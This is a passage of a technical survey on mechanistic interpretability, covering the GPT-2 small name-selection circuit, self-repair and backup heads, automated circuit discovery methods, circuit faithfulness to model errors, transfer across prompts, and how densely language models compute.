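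### Whether people could understand the right description

Even a unique and correct description might be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that succeeds on new data must have learned regularities in its training data. A network trained on random labels can only memorise them. They regard the internal structure that captures these regularities as an implicit explanation that researchers can try to extract. They count an extracted explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activity at each layer, so giving the same answers is not enough. This standard is stricter than the accuracy test for XOR circuits, but it too needs a rule for what counts as a match, and the result on non-linear maps shows how much depends on that rule.

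Regularity does not guarantee that people can follow the explanation. A zip file, for example, is a compressed version of a document but is harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains such explanatory knowledge, provided its knowledge falls within a certain class of complexity. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". Both assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and well-designed explanations.

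The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, meaning concepts that affect the network's behaviour but that nobody could translate into human terms. Spreading a concept over many neurons does not make it alien. The partial sum s would be just as easy to understand if the adder spread it over a thousand neurons, and a single neuron could respond to something people have no concept for.

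Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for the conjecture, and they leave the complexity class undefined, so nobody can yet prove or refute it. They say that if even the weak form is false, mechanistic interpretability cannot achieve its aim of explaining networks to people, and researchers who pursue it for AI safety should consider other methods. They add that if the strong form is true, people could eventually learn whatever explanatory knowledge such systems acquire, including discoveries in science and mathematics that no human has made.

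## Ablation tests of small circuits, and causes hidden by backups

According to Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery*, most researchers who looked inside language models before 2022 studied individual parts. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced a whole behaviour in GPT-2 small from input to output. Their account of how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" remains a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the model's mistakes.

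### A three-step algorithm in 26 heads

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues propose is short:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the remaining name.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced what one head sent to the output with what it sent when the sentence contained three unrelated names, while holding all the other heads at their original values. If the margin fell sharply, the head helped produce the answer. They then looked for the earlier heads that supplied those heads with information, and continued back towards the start of the sentence.

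| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy "John" to the position of the word after the first "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
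| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they would otherwise copy |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy names mainly after an ablation of the name movers |

Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover head would write if it drew information from a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

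They also replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. These heads turned out to carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Let T and P stand for the name signal and the position signal, with the value 1 for the original signal and −1 for one that points to the other name. The margin is then roughly

2.31P + 0.99T

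with an average error of 7% of the original margin. When both signals pointed to the wrong name, the model preferred "John" by 3.16, nearly as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". This is better evidence for the algorithm than a fall in the margin would be, because damage of almost any kind can lower a margin, whereas this intervention moved the answer to the name that the algorithm predicts.

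### The circuit's scores

The full model's average margin was 3.56. The circuit uses each of its 26 heads only at the token positions where that head has a role, which is 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Fixing the other pairs' outputs at their averages lowered the margin by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's margin.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative heads, came even closer, with a margin only 0.1 away from the model's. But a circuit that omits both heads that raise the margin and heads that lower it can match the model closely because the omissions cancel out. Negative heads lower the margin considerably. With the other negative head already ablated, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) reduced the circuit's margin from 4.07 to 3.13.

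The completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, is meant to expose such omissions. Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads and whole groups, such as all the name movers. The 26-head circuit did well on both, while the 13-head circuit often lost much more of its margin than the model did.

They then used a greedy search, adding one head at a time, to find sets whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ widely. Both circuits failed this test badly. For the 26-head circuit, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. In this test, the circuit differs from the model only in that the components outside it are frozen rather than active. Those components must therefore matter a great deal once the model has lost certain combinations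 of heads, even though freezing them has little effect when the circuit is intact. Wang and colleagues could not say what those components do, because the sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

The circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads passed narrowly. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value. Restoring one S-inhibition head after removing all four raised the margin from 0.24 to 1.01. Restoring the backup head 9.0, in the situation they chose for it, raised the margin only from 0.41 to 0.45.

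All these scores were measured with the model's 12 MLP layers running normally. Ablating any one layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all 11 later layers together gave a margin of −1.1, meaning the wrong name scored higher than the right one. The later layers are therefore jointly necessary, although each looks dispensable when ablated alone. The circuit explains which attention heads move the information about names, but it does not show that the rest of the network contributes nothing.

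### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three at once and found, to their surprise, that the margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, other heads were writing the answer instead. They selected eight of these, using a cut-off they admit was arbitrary. Four behaved much like the original name movers, but two copied both names equally and one favoured "John".

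A researcher who only removed heads and measured the margin would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching found them because it held the other heads fixed, so the backups could not respond.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it also occurs in other models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

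Self-repair was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Removing an attention layer that directly contributed 1 logit would therefore make it seem to contribute only about 0.3. In the examples shown, the compensation from attention came mainly from one later layer, while the others barely changed.

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work without them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would also favour robust networks, but they did not test this.

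Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text instead of one special task. They ablated single attention heads in several model families and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied so much from token to token that Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired". On some tokens, removing the head raised the correct answer's logit.

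These studies date from 2023 and early 2024, and their percentages may not apply to the much larger models now in use. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because some measure the restored logit for one token and others the restored margin between two names.

### Where the compensation comes from

Some self-repair comes from backups in the ordinary sense, spare parts that start working when the main one fails, but much of it works differently.

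McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined head 10.7, one of the negative heads in the name circuit. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it can suppress a second "love" and so make "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text remained.

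In the name task, the name movers promote "Mary" and the negative heads partly cancel this. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, so they lower the margin less. McDougall and colleagues found that this weaker suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads, including the backups, supply the rest through a different mechanism.

Neurons in MLP layers can have a similar effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron then stops subtracting. This looks like 70% repair, yet nothing has replaced the head. In one test on Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that a single neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, often made up for at least 10% of a head's direct contribution. But the neurons responsible changed with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron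 ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

The final rescaling step also compensates for ablations. It divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the step divides by a smaller number and everything that remains comes out larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the remainder by 2%. After the ablation, the logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers, although they regard the figure as a rough guide. This compensation is a side effect of the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the network has a backup component.

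The backup heads may do more than replace ablated heads. Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names in more general text with nothing ablated. The backups also began copying names in the name task when the researchers gave them the input that the name movers receive. This may be because several heads respond to the same signal, and the first to act removes it for the rest. That explanation would not apply to every head, since Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous token heads.

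These mechanisms affect how we should describe a head's importance. If a neuron cancels 0.7 of a head's contribution, the head really makes a difference of only 0.3 to the outcome. If a backup takes over, the small fall shows that the head is replaceable, but not that something else was producing the answer before the ablation.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that a cause can fail the test "without it, the effect would not have happened". *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of their standard cases to neural networks.

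In one example of overdetermination, Billy and Suzy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still break if only one throw were removed, so the test would count neither throw as a cause. The same could happen in a network if either of two neurons alone was enough to push a third close to its maximum.

In the preemption example, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. The name movers and their backups are similar. Mueller says that simple ablation finds the working cause and misses the backup. This is true only when the backup makes up for only part of the loss, as is usual in language models. If the backup were perfect, the outcome would not change and simple ablation would miss both causes, so researchers would need a method such as path patching that stops the backup from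 responding.

Joint tests can find what single ablations miss:

- For preemption, ablate the causes already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did.
- For overdetermination, ablate sets of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, so testing every set soon becomes impractical. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise.
- In either case, also activate components on inputs where they are normally inactive. If activating one produces the behaviour, it is a possible cause even if removing it has no effect.

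Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundant components usually add to one another's effects, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. But that effect can still fall below a search's threshold, as in network B.

Mueller objects to accepting a few missing causes in return for a simpler circuit, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the omissions would then be biased. The informal observation that name movers show self-repair but induction heads do not is consistent with this.

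Searches can also miss causes because the last event in a causal chain does not always depend on the first. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Her ducking depends on the boulder and her survival depends on her ducking, but she would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect another component without affecting the output.

Mueller found an example in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M. The circuit included a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing in it explained what activated the feature. Mueller reran the search using the feature's activity, instead of the model's answer, as the outcome. This revealed earlier features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The original circuit had omitted them because their effect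 on the final answer was too small.

### Automated search

Finding the name circuit took a great deal of work by hand, and researchers have since automated much of the process. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) tests the connections between components one at a time:

1. Start with the whole network and work backwards from the output.
2. Replace what one connection carries with its value on an altered sentence.
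3. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the original value.
4. Repeat for the remaining connections, and keep those that were restored as the circuit.

This requires a separate run of the model for each connection. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects together:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the altered one, and record what each component outputs.
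2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each component's output.
3. Multiply each rate by the difference between the two recorded outputs, and keep the components or connections with the largest estimated effects.

Edge pruning treats the search as an optimisation problem:

1. Give every connection an adjustable setting between "original value" and "altered value".
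2. Adjust all the settings together by gradient descent, rewarding agreement with the full model and penalising each connection kept.
3. Round the settings to obtain a circuit.

All three methods can miss perfect backups, such as the two interchangeable parts of network C. ACDC discards whichever part it tests first and keeps the other, which has then become indispensable. Attribution patching may discard both, because a slight change to either has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Edge pruning may discard one, because keeping both increases the penalty without improving the output. ACDC and edge pruning would then return a small, faithful but incomplete circuit.

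Backups are less of a problem when they compensate only partly for an ablated component. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair while preparing an automated search of this kind, and they conclude that ablation still gives some information because compensation is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. The search is more likely to misclassify components whose measured effect is near the threshold.

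### How the replacement affects the result

The rescaling step may help explain why circuit scores are so sensitive to the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues found.

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M in three ways and looked at the tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The model's final rescaling step enlarged the remaining stream on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 98.75% after mean ablation and on 90.66% after resample ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. No attention head or MLP layer comes after this head, so the rise can only have come from the rescaling. A researcher who used only zero ablation might have concluded that the head was harmful.

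An ablation therefore tests whether components are sufficient or necessary under a particular replacement. The 26 heads are sufficient for 87% of the margin if the MLP layers run normally and the other heads are fixed at their average output on sentences with three different names. Within that circuit, the four S-inhibition heads are jointly necessary for nearly all of the margin, because removing them leaves a margin of only 0.24. The three name movers write most of the answer when nothing is ablated, but they are not necessary for a large margin in the full model.

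Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than this evidence allows. If ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, that shows the effect of the chosen ablation on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises or that the effect will be the same on other prompts.

Choosing a less disruptive replacement value helps. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the rescaling factor at its original value during the experiment. But even an average or a value from another sentence can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, where it may not behave as it normally does.

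## What small circuits leave out: the model's errors and other inputs

GPT-2 small sometimes picks the wrong name. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", it gives "Courtney" a higher probability than "Sara". The three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed can't make this mistake, because it discards any name that occurs twice. Their 26-head circuit also gets this prompt right, predicting "Sara" when the other heads are fixed at their averages.

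### Agreement when the model is right and when it is wrong

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They divided prompts into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, and measured how often a circuit agrees with the model in each group. To agree on a prompt the model gets wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer.

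Zhang and colleagues counted an error on the name task whenever the model scored the repeated name above the other one. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts, or about 0.9%. The rate depends on the prompts and the scoring, since *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports about 20% errors for the same model. Zhang and colleagues then used mean ablation to test the hand-found circuit and three circuits from automated searches.

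| How researchers found the circuit | Size | Faithfulness F | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Refined attribution patching | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Tossing a coin between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. The hand-found circuit reproduces only 15% of them. On the other 85%, it gives the right answer, so it does the task better there than the model it is supposed to explain.

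The faithfulness score does not reveal this because it compares average margins. In the version of network B whose parts vary independently, the margin averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and it occasionally falls below zero. If we keep ten parts running and fix the other 90 at their averages, the average margin is still 3, but its standard deviation drops to about 0.3, and the circuit almost never makes a mistake. On a sentence where the full network's margin is zero, the circuit's margin will typically be about 2.7.

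Overall agreement is no better as a measure when errors are rare. From the figures above, the hand-found circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always chose the right name would agree on 99.1%, even though it would reproduce none of the model's errors.

With resample ablation instead, the hand-found circuit reproduces 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement on correct answers falls to 91.2%. Replacement values from another sentence can raise or lower the margin, so some of the extra matches may be accidental.

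### Tasks where the gap shrinks or disappears

Models tend to make errors when their margins are small, and a small disturbance can then change the answer. Circuits might therefore have trouble with close decisions in general, not with errors in particular. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors on the name task with correct answers that had nearly the same absolute margin. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit agreed with 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors, so close decisions do not explain the gap in this case.

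On some other tasks, differences in margin do explain much of the gap between a circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers and its agreement with the model's errors. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, tested on multiple-choice science questions, agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. When the correct answers were matched to the errors by margin, agreement on them was only 46.7%. But for a Gemma model on an easier set of science questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained after matching, even for circuits with 5 to 20% of the connections.

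In another task, a small four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, and it fails on 35% of the prompts. Under mean ablation, a circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. The circuit therefore had no deficit on errors, but it disagreed with the model on about a third of all prompts. A small gap between the two rates is thus not enough to show that a circuit is good. For a circuit found by hand, changing from mean to resample ablation narrowed the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

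The rarity of errors on the name task only partly explains why the circuit reproduces them poorly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Errors were common on a harder set of science questions, where the Gemma model got 38% of the prompts used in the search wrong. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

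### Recovering the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues next searched for components missing from the hand-found circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one type of token position. At every step, they used gradients to choose promising candidates, then tested them by restoring their real outputs. They favoured additions that reproduced more of the model's errors, and penalised size and any loss of more than half a percentage point of agreement on correct answers.

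The final circuit had 89 head-position nodes, 63 more than the original 26. On 26,000 held-out prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, this circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. On 5,200 fresh prompts, the loss was 0.85 points, which exceeded the half-point tolerance.

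The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement improved by only 31 prompts in 26,000. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would see little reason to make the circuit more than three times as large.

Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Adding almost any components helps somewhat, but the selected ones help much more. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the repeated name, by an amount that loses as many correct answers, reproduced only 20.4% of errors. The selected components also raised agreement under resample ablation, on both errors and correct answers.

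We can now trace why the model answers "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information from the position of the object, "bone", and this changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name. The name movers then pay more attention to "Courtney" and copy it. Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation on all 137 recovered errors:

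- They transferred only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit. It then gave the wrong name on 120 of the prompts.
- They replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would have read if the object had been "snack". The larger circuit then gave the right name on 107 prompts.
- They repeated the second test while holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed. The correction disappeared on 68 of those 107 prompts, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads, but not all of it.

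The researchers do not know which properties of an object such as a bone affect the choice. They found a second route, in which five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, making it harder for the name movers to retrieve. Transferring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Both routes pass through heads in the original circuit. Wang and colleagues identified components that select the name, but their circuit lacked some of the inputs that determine which name those components select.

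### The task or the model's behaviour

Wang and colleagues could reply that they set out to explain how GPT-2 small does the task, and that its failures are a different subject. This is a reasonable defence of the three-step algorithm, because the object makes little difference to how the model usually picks the right name, and a minimalist idealisation can ignore it. But the object is sometimes a difference-maker when we ask why the model picks the name it does on each prompt, and a circuit that ignores it gives the wrong answer to that question.

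The defence does not work for the automated circuits. In the searches that Zhang and colleagues ran on the name task, all three methods optimised circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, without using information about which name was correct. The target therefore included the model's errors, but the circuits still failed to reproduce most of them.

The choice also matters for anyone who uses circuits to diagnose failures. A circuit that outputs "Sara" cannot explain why the model produced "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two kinds of agreement separately. They consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for explaining a model's behaviour, because a circuit can give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

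### From one kind of prompt to another

Researchers usually search for a circuit on one set of prompts and name it after the whole task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether such circuits work on other versions of the same task. They made 32 versions of four tasks by changing sentence structure, subject matter or complexity. For example, one version of the name task has three people instead of two. They searched for a circuit on each version and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the one found on the test version by more than the estimated sampling noise.

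The comparison covered 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in the remaining 7, neither did. The name task accounted for 21 of the pairs, of which 3 transferred both ways, 14 one way and 4 neither way.

Some of the losses were large. In one task, the prompt says which object is in each box, then asks what one of the boxes contains. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

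High faithfulness on a varied set of prompts does not show that the model uses one mechanism for all of them. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of box questions and addition problems and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of these two circuits, so the search had combined two largely different mechanisms.

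To address this, they propose grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this put the two versions mostly in separate groups. The resulting circuits clearly divided the versions between them in four of these pairs, while random groups showed a division in two pairs. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

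In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier signals made each attention head attend where it did on a single prompt, rather than averaging over prompts. Their circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small fall into distinct clusters depending on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M depend more on small changes in wording. The same heads often appear in different clusters but receive different signals, so a list of heads could stay the same even when the model identifies the right name in a different way.

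### Many circuits for one mechanism

Different circuits can have the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth word. They kept this pattern fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training text. They tested five Pythia models under five conditions, four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran three searches per condition in each model, which gave them 75 circuits.

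The circuits had few connections in common. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same band, found with different samples of words, shared only 39%. Even so, circuits from the same band performed almost equally well on one another's test prompts.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections unique to one band improved accuracy more on that band than on others. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The accuracy gained on other bands was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the band where they had found the connections. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits.

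They also ran interchange interventions between prompts from different bands. In the same four models, the output switched to the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Makou and colleagues conclude that the model uses one copying mechanism for all the bands, and that the search returns one of many sets of connections that reproduce it well enough.

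This conclusion depends on the tests being able to detect a second mechanism. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their combined connections, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

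### Whether the two findings conflict

Makou and colleagues changed the words within a fixed pattern, while Rai and colleagues often changed what the model had to work out, such as which of eight objects the question concerned. The two studies' results agree where their tasks are most alike. Rai and colleagues also used a sequence-copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

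They also agree that shared connections don't reliably indicate shared mechanisms. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs that transferred only one way.

One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. That explanation does not directly apply to Rai and colleagues' circuits, which each contained the same share of the model's connections. But a one-way failure might still only mean that easier prompts left part of a shared mechanism undetected. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are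 stronger evidence of separate mechanisms, although they are only 5% of the total.

Makou and colleagues did not look for differences between token positions or features inside a component. They could therefore be right that each model uses the same components for rare and common words, but have missed differences in signals like those Franco and colleagues found between prompt formats.

### When a score prefers the worse circuit

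If many circuits can reproduce a behaviour, researchers need a score that selects the best one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) tested whether faithfulness scores do this reliably. They took published circuits for four tasks and the known circuits of ten specially constructed models. From each circuit, they made many others of the same size by randomly swapping some of its parts for an equal number from outside it.

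They gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the model's on 100 prompts. The behavioural score was always measured under resample ablation, and was usually the share of the circuit's answers on another 100 prompts that matched the model's. A pair of circuits is misranked when the one with the higher faithfulness score has the lower behavioural score. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that were misranked with each kind of ablation. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in behavioural score for those pairs, in percentage points.

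| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Naming a function's argument | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Forming an acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the task with years, the worse circuit ranked higher under zero ablation more than half the time. But the behavioural score uses resample ablation throughout, so the mean and zero columns partly reflect disagreement between ablation methods, which Miller and colleagues had already documented. The resample column is more informative because both its scores use the same kind of replacement. In half of that column's misrankings, the circuit ranked higher was worse by one percentage point or less. Geng and colleagues ran each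 test prompt with three different replacement sentences, so one point is only about three answers in 300 on most of these tasks. But in 333 of the 2,879 misrankings, the difference was at least five points.

Faithfulness under resample ablation also misranked circuits found by four automated search methods. For the same four tasks, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was below two points for every method. Using differences in logits or probabilities to measure faithfulness gave similar misranking rates.

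The behavioural score also has a flaw, because it combines correct answers and errors. If errors on the name task are as rare as Zhang and colleagues found, a test set of 100 prompts contains about one error, so the "better" circuit could miss nearly every error the model makes and still score well.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to the way ablation alters the rest of the model while a circuit runs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. In 96 cases, restoring at least one of these sets meant that the better circuit received the better faithfulness score, both on the prompts used to find the set and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered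 was enough.

The restored signals might only provide normal working conditions for the circuit, or they might supply information that the circuit cannot compute and that an explanation should include, such as the information about "bone". If restoring a signal changes a ranking, researchers still don't know which of these the signal does, so they would have to trace what it contributes, as Zhang and colleagues did for the names.

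## How many parts a prediction needs, and whether training can lower the number

Researchers usually choose a circuit's size in advance, then measure how much of the behaviour it reproduces. They can also start from the full prediction and measure how much of the network is needed to produce it. A group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona took the second approach twice in 2026 and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

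### Two measurements of computation density

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues published the first measurements in *Sparse or Dense?* in January 2026. They divided each network into very fine edges. An edge is what a single attention head moves from one token position to another, what an MLP layer adds at one position, or what the residual stream carries forward at one position. They kept some edges, set the rest to zero and compared the reduced network's predictions with the full network's.

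The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, not only the margin between two tokens. It uses the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

P(v) is the probability the full model gives to token v, Q(v) is the probability the reduced network gives it, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the full model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 30% and "the" 20%, and the reduced network gives them 70%, 20% and 10%, the differences are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points. The distance is half their total, 0.2, which is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two predictions equal. Both networks rank "Mary" first, so comparing only their most likely tokens would show no difference.

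Kervadec and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 pieces of Wikipedia text, each about 20 words long. As they kept more edges, the error fell roughly in a straight line, with no sudden drop. They summarised each curve by the area under it, which they called computation density. A density near 0 means that a few edges suffice. Most of the texts had densities around the middle of the range. For comparison, Network B, whose 100 parts contribute equally, would have a density of 0.5 if we measured the missing share of its margin in the same way. In OLMo2-7B, keeping 30% of the edges recovered at best the tokens that make up the top 20% of the probability, which is enough to get the most likely token right but little more. The researchers concluded that computation in language models is generally dense, and that this casts doubt on the search for small circuits.

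In May 2026, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues reported "pervasive sparsity" in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*). About 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token, and 1% recovered the top 40 to 60% of the probability. Beyond the top 10%, each further slice of probability multiplied the number of edges needed by about the same factor.

We would expect this pattern if each edge's contribution were inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth-largest edge contributed a tenth as much as the largest and the hundredth-largest contributed a hundredth as much. Edges 11 to 100 would then add about as much as edges 101 to 1,000. Contributions in such a network are spread less evenly than in network B, but much more evenly than in a network where five parts supply nearly everything.

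### What may explain the reversal

The May paper doesn't mention the January result, so we have to infer why the two differ. The choice of models is an unlikely reason, because OLMo2-7B and several others appear in both studies. The texts were twice as long in May, which makes some difference. The number of attention edges grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so the longer texts had about four times as many. But even if they needed no more edges than the shorter texts, the share needed would fall only by a factor of about four, far less than the fall from more than 30% to less than 1%.

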